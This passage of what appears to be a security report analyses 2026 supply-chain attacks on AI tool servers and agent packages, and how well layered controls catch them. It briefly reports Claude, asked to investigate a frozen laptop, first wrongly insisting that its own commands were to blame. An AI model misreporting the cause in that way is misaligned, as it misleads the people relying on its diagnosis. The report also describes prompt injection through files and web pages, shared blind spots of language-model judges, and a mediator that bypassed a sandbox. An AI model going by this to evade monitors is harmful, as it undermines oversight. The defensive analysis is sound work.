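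Narrow credentials would not have helped much either, because the server's job is to send email. After the discovery, either replacing the server's key or removing the server would have stopped the copies. Koi advises victims to search their mail logs for the attacker's address and replace any credentials they sent by email.

### LiteLLM (March 2026)

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many AI companies. It reached one developer's laptop by a long route:

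1. On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP misused a service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also poisoned 75 of the 76 version tags of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system.
2. LiteLLM's build system downloaded the newest Trivy whenever it ran. As JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains, it didn't fix the version or verify a hash.
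3. Trivy ran in an environment that also contained LiteLLM's publishing credentials. These were static secrets in environment variables, according to LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*. The malicious scanner could simply copy them.
4. On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, the Python package registry.
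5. At the company FutureSearch, the coding assistant Cursor automatically started a tool server that the team had mostly stopped using. The server depended on LiteLLM without naming a version, so `uvx` downloaded the malicious release minutes after its upload.

Version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run without a tool call. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, environment variables, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them, and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain that LiteLLM doesn't own. On a machine in a Kubernetes cluster, it also tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install itself on every node.

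Because of a bug, each copy of the malware started Python, which started another copy, until the laptop had about 11,000 processes and froze. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* recounts that Claude, asked to investigate, first insisted that its own normal commands were responsible. The engineer didn't believe it, and further questioning led to the package in the `uvx` cache. Without the bug, the theft would probably have gone unnoticed for much longer.

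Sources differ on how long the malware was available and how often it was downloaded. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI operates the registry and breaks that time down into stages, so its figures are probably the most reliable. The download count still doesn't show how many machines the malware infected, because automated build systems can download the same package many times.

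FutureSearch reported minimal damage to itself. In August, however, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive from the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). That suggests wide exposure, although a company's domain could also appear in data stolen from one of its suppliers.

Reviewing the tool server beforehand would not have revealed the attack, because the library was clean at the time. A frozen installation would have prevented it. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, for example, were unaffected because the image used fixed dependency versions. But FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM (88%) allowed the malicious versions. Waiting three days before installing new releases, as PyPI recommends, would also have avoided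 them.

A fleet scan could have found the package in the cache afterwards and shown whose credentials needed replacing. A good inventory might have shown that the tool server was mostly out of use, and if somebody had then removed it, Cursor could not have started it.

Default deny would probably have kept the stolen files from leaving the laptop, since the server had no need for that domain. An approval prompt is weaker protection, because Cursor requested network access as the machine was freezing, and a user who saw a familiar name in the address might well have approved it. Blocking outside destinations wouldn't have stopped the malware from crashing the machine or spreading inside a cluster.

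A broker would have protected the tool server's own credentials, but the malware searched the whole machine for others. Running the server in a container with no access to the user's home folder would have prevented the malware from reaching most of those.

### LiteLLM again (October 2026)

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system and began moving to short-lived publishing credentials. LiteLLM acknowledges that its pipeline still built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

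The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the project's analysis. In May, somebody put a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to obtain a token with owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's repositories on GitHub. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and used one to start a release and the other to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed a rule that required approval from one specific device.

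PyPI recorded about 49,000 downloads before the quarantine. This time, some container images were malicious too, including those tagged `latest`. An organisation that had pinned an earlier image by its hash would have kept the clean copy. As in March, reviewing an earlier version would not have helped, and a fleet scan could have found the bad release afterwards. The effect of an egress policy would have depended on where the malware sent the stolen credentials.

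The October attack is unusually direct evidence for secrets management because the project itself traced the attack to a key it had failed to revoke. Revoking the key in May would have closed this route, although the attacker might have found another. A GitHub token with fewer permissions would also have limited what the master key could give access to.

The attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours. A one-hour token copied early in the attack could have expired before the attacker tried it, although the malware could have copied a replacement if it was still running.

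### Mini Shai-Hulud (May 2026)

Mini Shai-Hulud was a malware worm that spread itself by using stolen access to publish more malicious packages. According to LiteLLM's notice, the security company Aikido discovered it on 11 May 2026, and it affected more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. The worm didn't specifically target tool servers, but a server that used one of these packages could have installed it.

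The best-documented part concerns TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications. The attackers planted code in cached files that the project's release system later loaded. That code extracted a short-lived publishing token from the system's memory and used it to publish malicious releases. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports 84 malicious versions across 42 TanStack packages. Security Boulevard's *the tanstack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) reports that the publishing took less than seven minutes in total, and that the release system's normal publishing step never ran because the tests had failed.

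The malicious releases carried valid provenance attestations because they came through TanStack's own release system. StepSecurity considers this the first documented npm worm to produce valid attestations. An organisation that required an attestation from the correct repository would have accepted the malware. The short-lived token didn't prevent the attack either, because the attackers' code was running where the project used the token.

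The malware in the TanStack packages ran during installation. It looked for cryptocurrency wallets and for credentials for cloud services, AI tools, messaging apps and build systems. It sent what it found to a domain belonging to the messaging network Session, apparently because companies rarely block it. As a fallback, it used stolen GitHub tokens to save the encrypted data in repositories the attackers controlled.

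A blocklist of known malicious domains would probably have let the first route through. Default deny would have blocked it unless a server needed Session. The fallback is harder to block because many servers legitimately need GitHub.

Limiting the credentials could have closed this gap. According to The Hacker News, the fallback depended on stolen GitHub tokens. If the malware had found no token, or only one that couldn't write to repositories, the upload would presumably have failed even with GitHub on the allowlist. Limiting credentials wouldn't help if the attacker put their own token in the code.

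A later wave relied on GitHub from the start. SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes how an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a popular caching library, on 4 August. Within hours the worm had spread to more than 1,280 packages and put the stolen data in a public GitHub repository. The keyv releases again had valid provenance. Many of the packages were compromised because build systems installed the malware while holding their own publishing tokens.

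The available counts cover packages, so they don't show how many organisations lost credentials in May. A frozen installation made before the attack would have kept the malicious releases out, but an earlier code review would not have, because the releases came after it. A fleet scan of package versions could have found affected machines once researchers had published a list of the malicious releases.

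Removing the package might not have been enough. The malware could add itself to the start-up settings of Claude Code and VS Code, and it installed a program that watched for GitHub tokens and sent them out again. A scan therefore had to check those settings and look for that program too. Security Boulevard also warns that the malware retaliates if users revoke their tokens, so it would have made sense to disconnect and isolate the machine first, then revoke the tokens from a clean one.

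### dforge-mcp (September 2026)

On 9 September 2026, an attacker took over a maintainer's account for `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, a legitimate tool server on npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports findings from the security company CloudSEK, which suspects the attacker got in through malware on a developer's machine. The attacker edited the release workflow so that any change to the main branch would trigger a release, then made the workflow publish without approval.

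The first attempt, version 0.2.20, couldn't be installed. Version 0.2.21 worked and remained the latest release for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. Its provenance attestation was valid and correctly named the attacker's commit in the real repository.

The malicious code was a single line in a 99 KB file. It ran when the host application started the server, so a machine that had installed the package but not launched the server was unaffected. The line started a four-stage process that ended with a remote shell, a program that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The attacker can then look around and choose what data to take and where to send it.

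CloudSEK's report, published on 20 September, found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation. The short window of 36 minutes may explain this. A machine that rebuilt its environment every 48 hours, as in the earlier example, would have had about a 1.2% chance of doing so in that time. In a fleet of 100 such machines, about one infection would be expected, assuming that they all used this server and started it right away.

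Reviewing an earlier version or checking provenance would not have prevented the infection. Freezing versions would have, unless the team had made its lock file during those 36 minutes. CloudSEK advises treating any lock file that contains version 0.2.21 as a warning sign. A one-day waiting period would also have prevented the infection. Blocking installation scripts would not have, because the code ran only when the server started.

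Version matching would have found the package only after a delay. By the time of CloudSEK's report, the public vulnerability databases OSV and GitHub had no advisory for it, so a scanner that relied on them would not have flagged the release for at least 11 days. The final program also deleted itself from the disk as it ran. A scan could still have found the installed package or traces from the earlier stages, if someone had configured it to look for them.

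Default deny would probably have cut off the remote shell, because the shell needed a connection to the attacker. Default deny might have failed if the attacker had used a service that the server was allowed to contact. In another repository, CloudSEK also found related malware that read its settings from a cryptocurrency transaction, which left no domain for the authorities to seize. A blocklist would be poorly suited to stopping that malware, but limiting the server to a few approved hosts might keep the malware from reaching the transaction.

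With a broker, the attacker could have misused the server's own keys only while the shell was open, but could still have copied any other credentials on the machine.

### MemTensor (September 2026)

Two weeks later, an attacker published malicious versions of MemOS, MemTensor's memory system for AI agents. The attack affected three versions of a plugin for the AI agent OpenClaw and one of the MemOS Python package. Socket, a company that monitors software packages, reported it on 23 September (Zanki, 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*).

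SC Media reports that the plugin's malware ran when OpenClaw's gateway started, and again whenever a user's prompt caused the agent to retrieve a memory. The Python version ran as soon as another program loaded it. Both searched for credentials to services such as GitHub, Amazon's cloud, Slack and Stripe. The plugin also exposed users' prompts to the attacker. All versions contacted the same outside domain.

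Socket found signs in the code that the malware could use stolen publishing tokens to spread to other packages, but the code alone doesn't show whether it did. There is no published count of victims. The project's roughly 11,500 GitHub stars indicate interest but are a poor guide to how many people installed those four versions.

Checking where a release came from would have been more useful here. The malicious npm versions came from an account that had published genuine releases, but they lacked the source-commit record that the project's normal build system adds. An organisation that rejected releases without this record would have blocked them. The March versions of LiteLLM similarly had no matching release on GitHub. The same kind of check would not have caught dforge-mcp or Mini Shai-Hulud, because the attackers used the projects' real release systems.

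Freezing an earlier version would have prevented the infection. An earlier review would not have, because the version it approved was clean. A fleet scan could have found the bad versions after Socket reported them, if it covered agent plugins and Python packages. A scan limited to MCP configuration files would probably have missed both.

The malware used a single domain, so a default-deny egress policy would have blocked its known route. But the policy would have had to apply to OpenClaw itself, because the plugin ran as part of the agent, and an agent that browses the web is hard to restrict to a short list of allowed domains.

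A credential broker would have kept the protected keys out of the plugin's reach, but not the prompts, which might include customer data, unpublished plans or a password typed into the chat. The practical response is to assume the attacker has everything users entered while the plugin was active, and to replace any credentials in those prompts.

### Fake exchange servers (November 2026)

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported fake exchange servers that people cloned from GitHub. Their malicious code started running before an agent had called a tool, so a prompt asking users to approve tool calls or a hook checking those calls would have come too late.

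These servers arrived as cloned repositories, which don't have to pass through a package registry, so a registry's quarantine or a waiting period for new packages might not apply. Freezing would not have helped, because the servers were malicious from the start.

A review before installation would have had the best chance of preventing the attack. The reviewer could have read the start-up code before running anything and asked the exchange whether it had published the server. Scanning the repository might also have found that code. A fleet scan would have found the clone only after it was on somebody's machine, and perhaps after it had run.

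The effect of an egress policy would have depended on whether the allowlist included the destination where the code sent data. The effect of secrets management would have depended on what the code was looking for. For example, an exchange key with narrow permissions can limit trading or withdrawals, but it doesn't protect a wallet file elsewhere on the machine.

### The attacks compared

In the table, "prevented" means the malicious code would not have run on the organisation's machines. "Limited" means it would have run but the attacker would have gained less. "Detected later" means the organisation could have found the problem after the code arrived, usually after it had run. "Unknown" means the outcome depends on unresolved details of the attack.

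| Attack | Review before approval | Freezing the approved version | Fleet scan | Egress policy | Secrets management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Prevented | Prevented | Detected later | No effect | No effect |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No effect | Prevented | Detected later | Limited | Limited |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No effect | Prevented | Detected later | Unknown | Limited |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | No effect | Prevented | Detected later | Limited | Limited |
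| dforge-mcp | No effect | Prevented | Detected later | Limited | Limited |
| MemTensor | No effect | Prevented | Detected later | Limited | Limited |
| Fake exchange servers | Prevented | No effect | Detected later | Unknown | Unknown |

These entries are inferences, even where some of the evidence is direct, as with LiteLLM's container image and Koi's detection of postmark-mcp. They also assume that the organisation had approved a clean version where one existed. Anyone who first installed dforge-mcp during the 36 minutes when it was malicious would have had no clean copy to freeze.

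Four rows of the table are identical because those attacks worked in a similar way. Each turned a trusted package malicious, usually briefly, and gave the attacker access to credentials or the machine. Freezing works well against such attacks. It looks less effective against a server that was already malicious when the organisation approved it, and the table contains only one of those.

### Why known attacks are a biased sample

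Researchers can study only the attacks that someone has discovered. The March malware in LiteLLM crashed a laptop, and a security company was watching postmark-mcp, a public package, when its behaviour changed. A quieter theft through a remote server might leave nothing for an outside researcher to examine, so the known cases can't show how often each kind of attack happens.

Attacks that a control stops are also less likely to become public. If a proxy blocks an unfamiliar connection, the team may remove the server without learning what the code was trying to do. A frozen installation leaves even less evidence, because it never downloads the malicious release.

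Any of these controls could look worse than it is if successful attacks become public more often than blocked ones. In an invented example, attackers target 100 organisations that use default deny, and the rule stops 80 of the attacks. If one in 20 of the blocked attacks and half of the successful ones become public, people will hear about 4 blocked attacks and 10 successful ones. The rule will appear to fail 71% of the time, although it failed 20% of the time.

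The bias can also make egress rules look more effective than they are. Malware that contacts a strange domain is easier to spot than malware that sends data through an approved service, so more of the second kind may go undiscovered. Security companies also choose which discoveries to publish, and many sell the controls they recommend. To estimate success rates, researchers would need records of both blocked and successful attacks from organisations that had agreed in advance to report them.

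## Whether several controls fail together

An egress policy that blocked the attacker's domain would have hindered four of the attacks above, and so would narrow credentials that left little to steal. Using several controls can help because an attack that gets past one may fail against another. A second control adds less protection if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first.

### Multiplying miss rates

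A control's miss rate is the share of attacks it fails to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet scan misses 20% of attacks, an egress policy 30% and limits on credentials 40%. If the misses are independent, an attack that gets past one control is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4% of attacks get past all three controls, compared with 20% for the best single control.

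For any two controls, A and B, the general formula is:

P(A and B miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is zero if the misses are independent. It is positive if attacks that get past A also tend to get past B, and negative if B usually stops the attacks that get past A. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that if the covariance is positive, backup components fail together more often than the product of their failure rates predicts.

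Now suppose that the same 10% of attacks get past all three controls, and that the misses are independent among the other 90%. The overall miss rates stay at 20%, 30% and 40%, so out of every 100 attacks, the controls miss 10, 20 and 30 of the remaining 90. The share that gets past everything is:

0.10 + 0.90 × (10/90) × (20/90) × (30/90) ≈ 0.107

That is 10.7%, more than four times the earlier figure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, gives the same formula for two safety barriers. The formula accounts for common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several controls at once.

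Nearly all of the 10.7% comes from the shared blind spot, so improving one control outside it barely helps. If the scan's miss rate fell from 20% to 15% but the shared 10% remained, the combined miss rate would be 10.4%. If instead the shared part fell to 5% and each control kept its original overall miss rate, the combined rate would be 6.5%. Adding a fourth control with the same blind spot could not bring the combined rate below 10%.

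The calculation also works only if "miss" means the same thing for every control. A scan that detects a malicious server the day after the server stole a key has still missed the theft.

### Easy and hard attacks

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this reasoning to intrusion detectors, which watch a network or computer for signs of attack. They drew on earlier research into using separately written programs as backups for one another. In experiments, the programs' failures were often strongly correlated, not independent as engineers had hoped, but combining the programs still made systems much more reliable on average.

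One reason is that some attacks are harder than others for every detector to catch. Suppose half of all attacks send data to an unknown host and half send it through a permitted service. Control A misses 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second, so it misses 30% overall. Control B also misses 30% overall, with either the same weakness as A or the opposite one. In both cases, suppose A and B miss attacks independently of each other within each kind.

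| Pair of controls | Both miss: unknown host | Both miss: permitted service | Both miss: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has the same weakness as A | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| B has the opposite weakness | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates would predict that each pair misses 9% of attacks, but the first pair misses more than that and the second misses fewer. The gap would widen if attackers noticed the weakness and sent everything through permitted services, because the first pair would then miss 25% of attacks while the second would still miss 5%.

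Littlewood and Strigini call the second approach "tailored diversity", in which each control should be especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. To choose such controls, an organisation needs miss rates for each type of attack, because an overall average doesn't show how they differ.

### Fixed rules and language models

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) directly tested whether checks that approve or block an agent's proposed actions fail independently. The test used 1,119 written examples, 560 of which should have been blocked. The five checks were a set of 174 fixed text patterns and four language models acting as judges.

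| Pair of checks | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one model | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each model in the table missed 10.5% on its own, and the rules missed 13.4%. Adding a second model halved the miss rate, whereas adding the rules cut it to about an eighth, even though the rules were less accurate on their own.

A more accurate check doesn't always add protection, either. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (this time counting referrals to a human as misses). But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three models had let through.

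The models may overlap so much because they share weaknesses or because some actions are hard for any judge to assess. Yang attributed 32% to 62% of the overlap to difficulty, depending on the method. The good result for rules is less reliable than it looks, because their developers had improved them using some of the test examples. On a set the developers hadn't used, the rules missed 52.9%, and when the rules were paired with a model, their failures were about midway between independent and completely overlapping. Nobody in the test was trying to evade the checks. Even so, an organisation that already has a scanner based on a language model should expect less from a second one than from a control that works differently.

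### Application records and system calls

Controls can also differ in the evidence they examine. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built Agent Cross-Layer Evidence, a collection of 4,047 agent sessions. For each session, an application record contains the user's request, the tool catalogue and the agent's transcript. A second record lists system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact another machine.

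The attacks included tampered copies of 31 real tool servers, as well as instructions planted in files and web pages. The researchers gave ten detectors each record separately and then both together. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random malicious session as more suspicious than a random session from the comparison group. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are average scores for three of the 12 kinds of attack:

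| Attack | Application record | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies data to a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| A retrieved document contains planted instructions | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| An attacker biases the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The secret copying never appears in the transcript, so the application record is almost useless for detecting it. The planted instructions work through text and leave few distinctive system calls, which makes them hard to detect in a system-call record. The two records are therefore close to the complementary pair in the earlier example.

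All ten detectors scored highest with both records when they had been given examples of the same kinds of attack, and seven of the ten did so without such examples. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scored 0.850 on unfamiliar attacks with both records and 0.750 with system calls alone.

More evidence didn't always help. The highest score on unfamiliar attacks, 0.922, came from a small language model that saw only system calls. The same model scored 0.791 when it saw both records. When the researchers hid network addresses and temporary file paths and retrained the model, its system-call score fell to 0.759. Some of its success may therefore have depended on details of the test, such as the stand-in attacker addresses, which came from ranges reserved for documentation.

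King and colleagues also ran Cisco's scanner, using only its pattern rules, on 1,871 sessions from the part of the collection with tampered servers. It flagged 15.9% of malicious sessions and 16.3% of benign ones, so its alerts were almost useless for telling them apart. The scanner reads only the tool catalogue, which was unchanged in 52 of the 82 tampered versions.

Independence alone doesn't make a second detector worth adding. Of the 731 malicious sessions, the scanner missed 84.1%, XGBoost missed 7.8%, and both missed the same 6.7%. That is close to the 6.6% expected if their misses were independent, but a detector that flagged sessions at random would look independent too. Adding the scanner to XGBoost would catch eight more malicious sessions and raise the false positive rate from 3.8% to at least 16.3%.

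System-call records are no better if the detector doesn't suit agents. In a test of the default rules of Falco, a widely used monitor, at least one rule fired in every session, including harmless ones. The rules flag actions such as starting a command shell as suspicious, but coding agents do this routinely.

These results come from synthetic attacks in which the researchers wrote the tampering, used fake credentials and intercepted all outside traffic. They therefore can't show how often real attacks leave such traces, or how well the detectors would work against an attacker trying to evade them. Malicious sessions were also far more common than they would be in a real organisation, as in most test sets.

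The detectors examined each session after it ended, so the study doesn't show whether an alarm would have come before a stolen key left the machine. This matters a lot if the detector is meant to back up an egress policy.

### When scanners disagree

Two studies of agent skills compare scanners on a much larger scale. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the agent OpenClaw. Three scanners had checked them: VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus products; a set of static code and text rules; and SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills. Of those flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 0.69% of all the skills examined.

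Low overlap between the scanners' flags could mean that each scanner finds dangers the others miss, or that they produce different false alarms. A count of flags can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The overlap is low partly because two of the scanners rarely flag anything. The static rules flagged 6.57% of skills, so all three scanners could have flagged at most that share. All three actually flagged 0.69% of skills, nearly three times the roughly 0.25% expected if their flags were independent.

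Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for SkillSpector's maker, NVIDIA, favour the explanation that the tools complement each other. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that the registry had judged malicious. SkillSpector flagged only 6.8% of them, but 75.3% of the skills judged suspicious. This fits the tools' purposes, since antivirus products look for harmful files and SkillSpector looks for risky behaviour. But the registry's judgements came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so they are weak evidence that the flags were correct.

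In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) report that the three scanners on the same registry disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. Two human reviewers then examined 180 skills, sampled from a pool of 276, without seeing the scanners' output. They marked any skill with a concern that deserved human review, which is a broader category than malware.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
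|---|---|---|
| Scanner based on a language model | 61% | 19% |
| Static rules | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |
| A flag from any of the three | about 65% | about 31% |

The last row is calculated from the study's other figures. Combining all three scanners would raise recall by about four percentage points over the language model alone, and the false positive rate by about 12. In the pool of 276 skills, the other two scanners would add about 25 alerts, of which about five would be correct. Together the three missed about 35% of the skills that deserved review, compared with 23% if their misses had been independent. The scanners therefore shared many misses despite their low overlap. The pool is small and contains only skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the figures may not hold for the whole registry, let alone for tool servers.

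Using more scanners can add false alarms. In the earlier example, one scanner with a 5% false positive rate raised about 100 false alerts on 2,000 servers. Three such scanners with independent errors would raise about 285 if any one could trigger an alert. Using two scanners and requiring both to flag a server would cut false alerts to about five, but if each had 80% recall, their combined recall would fall to 64%. It therefore makes sense to require agreement for automatic blocking, while a flag from one scanner could still put a server in the queue for review.

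### Which threats have several defences

*MCP-DPT* compares 49 kinds of attack with 13 defences designed for MCP. The counts are very uneven:

| Attack | Defences that address it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 11 |
| Prompt injection (text that overrides the model's instructions) | 8 |
| Harmful installation instructions in a package | 3 |
| Interception of messages between client and server | 1 |
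| Running an attacker's code on the host | 1 |
| Redirecting the agent's sequence of steps | 0 |
| Delivering a harmful program file | 0 |

The survey counts a defence if its design could reasonably address the attack, even if no one has shown that it works. For example, it counts Cisco's scanner as a defence against tool poisoning, but King and colleagues found that the scanner's pattern rules missed instructions phrased in unfamiliar ways.

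The eleven defences are also not independent, because several of them read the same tool descriptions. A server that behaves badly but has clean descriptions could get past all of those defences at once.

The survey covers only defences made for MCP, so its low counts overstate the lack of protection. Ordinary encryption protects messages in transit, and a container can restrict a harmful program file. An organisation looking for its next control would still do better to start by checking whether its general security tools cover the attacks at the bottom of the table than to buy another scanner for tool descriptions.

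### Common causes

Controls that look separate can fail together if they depend on the same thing. The causes below follow from how the controls work. There seem to be no published figures on how often each cause defeats several controls in practice.

If one administrator account can edit the approved list of servers, the egress proxy's allowlist and the credential broker's settings, an attacker who signs in with it can approve a malicious server, allow its destination and give it a key. The controls don't stop the attacker because they are all working as configured. Separate accounts help if one stolen password or login session doesn't open them all. Requiring a second person's approval helps only if it comes from a different account.

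A fleet scanner, a package mirror and a list of blocked domains may all rely on the same vendor's database of known threats. If that database doesn't yet list a malicious release, all three will miss it. The malicious dforge-mcp version was absent from two public databases for at least 11 days, so adding a second scanner that used the same databases would not have helped. A default-deny policy doesn't depend on such a database.

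If the scanner, proxy and broker all run on Ana's laptop, malware that gains administrator rights there may be able to switch off all three, and a crash could stop them all. Littlewood and Strigini suggest running paired detectors on separate hosts so that one doesn't affect the other. An organisation can likewise put the proxy and broker on another machine, and have a central system raise an alert when a laptop's scanner stops reporting.

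Running controls on separate machines doesn't protect against every shared cause of failure. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which direct computers to the right part of the address system. If each server has a different password, an attacker who has to guess them all has about 13 times the work. But if all 13 run software with the same flaw, an attacker who has exploited it on one can break into the other 12 with almost no extra effort.

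An egress policy and a server's credentials often allow the same thing, because both follow from the server's job. That is how postmark-mcp's hidden copies of emails got past both. In the comparison of real attacks, the likely effect of both controls is clear in five cases. Both would have limited the harm in four, and neither would have in the fifth. Five attacks are far too few to measure a correlation, but these two controls plausibly fail together when an attacker misuses the server's normal function.

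A security tool can itself let an attacker in, as the compromised Trivy scanner did before the March attack on LiteLLM. A fleet scanner therefore shouldn't hold credentials for the other controls.

### Tests of controls in combination

No published controlled test seems to combine fleet scanning, an egress policy and secrets management. The closest experiments each cover part of this combination.

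In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave a coding agent small tasks, some of which involved uploading a report to an approved service. The attacks planted instructions in text the agent read, for example to send a secret to the same service. Singh and Srinivasa tested a guard that checks the agent's proposed actions and a sandbox with no network access, separately and together. In the combined version, a separate program called a mediator sent the requests the guard had approved. They ran 110 trials on one set of tasks and 300 on a larger set, and judged the results by what arrived at the service.

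With the sandbox alone, the attacks caused no observed harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless trials in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second. The mediator made the legitimate uploads work again, but it also delivered secrets because the guard had checked only the destination.

Here, the combined system let through attacks that the sandbox alone had stopped, because the mediator opened a route around the sandbox. The formulas above don't cover this case. In them, an attack has to beat every control, so adding one can never increase the share of attacks that get through. Organisations open a similar route whenever they add an exception or a gateway to make a strict control usable.

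Singh and Srinivasa then had the mediator check the content of each upload for known secrets. All the harmless tasks succeeded, but two attacks in the larger set still got a secret out. In a small follow-up, a rule that accepted only an exact report format blocked both attacks, but it also blocked two harmless reports with slightly different formatting. A more flexible version accepted the harmless reports and still blocked both attacks, but it was tested in only four trials. All the main trials used one fairly small model, and none included a fleet scan or a credential broker.

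*ACLE-MCP* (2026) comes closer to testing egress and credential controls together. Its system for remote tool servers ties each token to its holder and limits which other services a server may contact. The complete system blocked all 190 attack samples. The researchers also tested it with one part removed at a time. Without the check on the token's holder, attackers could reuse stolen tokens. Without the limits on other services, a server could pass requests to undeclared destinations and reach internal cloud services. Each control stopped attacks that the rest of the system didn't, which is good evidence that they complement each other. However, the samples were repeated runs of a small set of scenarios, and the test didn't include a fleet scan.

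Combined controls can also interfere with ordinary work. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an experiment in which a full set of defences raised false positives to 21.6% and cut the share of tasks completed from 93.5% to 78.4%.

A proper test of the three runtime controls would need eight versions of the same system, one for each combination from none to all three. Each version would face the same attacks and harmless tasks. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes a similar test of other controls, which removed mechanisms from copies of an MCP-style system and reran the full set of attacks and legitimate tasks on each copy. If an attack still fails after a check is removed, another check covers it.

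A test of 100 attacks would usually be enough to show whether the controls in the first example share the 10% blind spot. About two attacks would get past all three controls if the misses were independent, and about 11 if the controls shared the blind spot. The attacks would have to differ from one another, because 100 variations on one stolen key would mostly measure a single weakness. Some should come from people who know which controls are in place and are trying to beat all of them.
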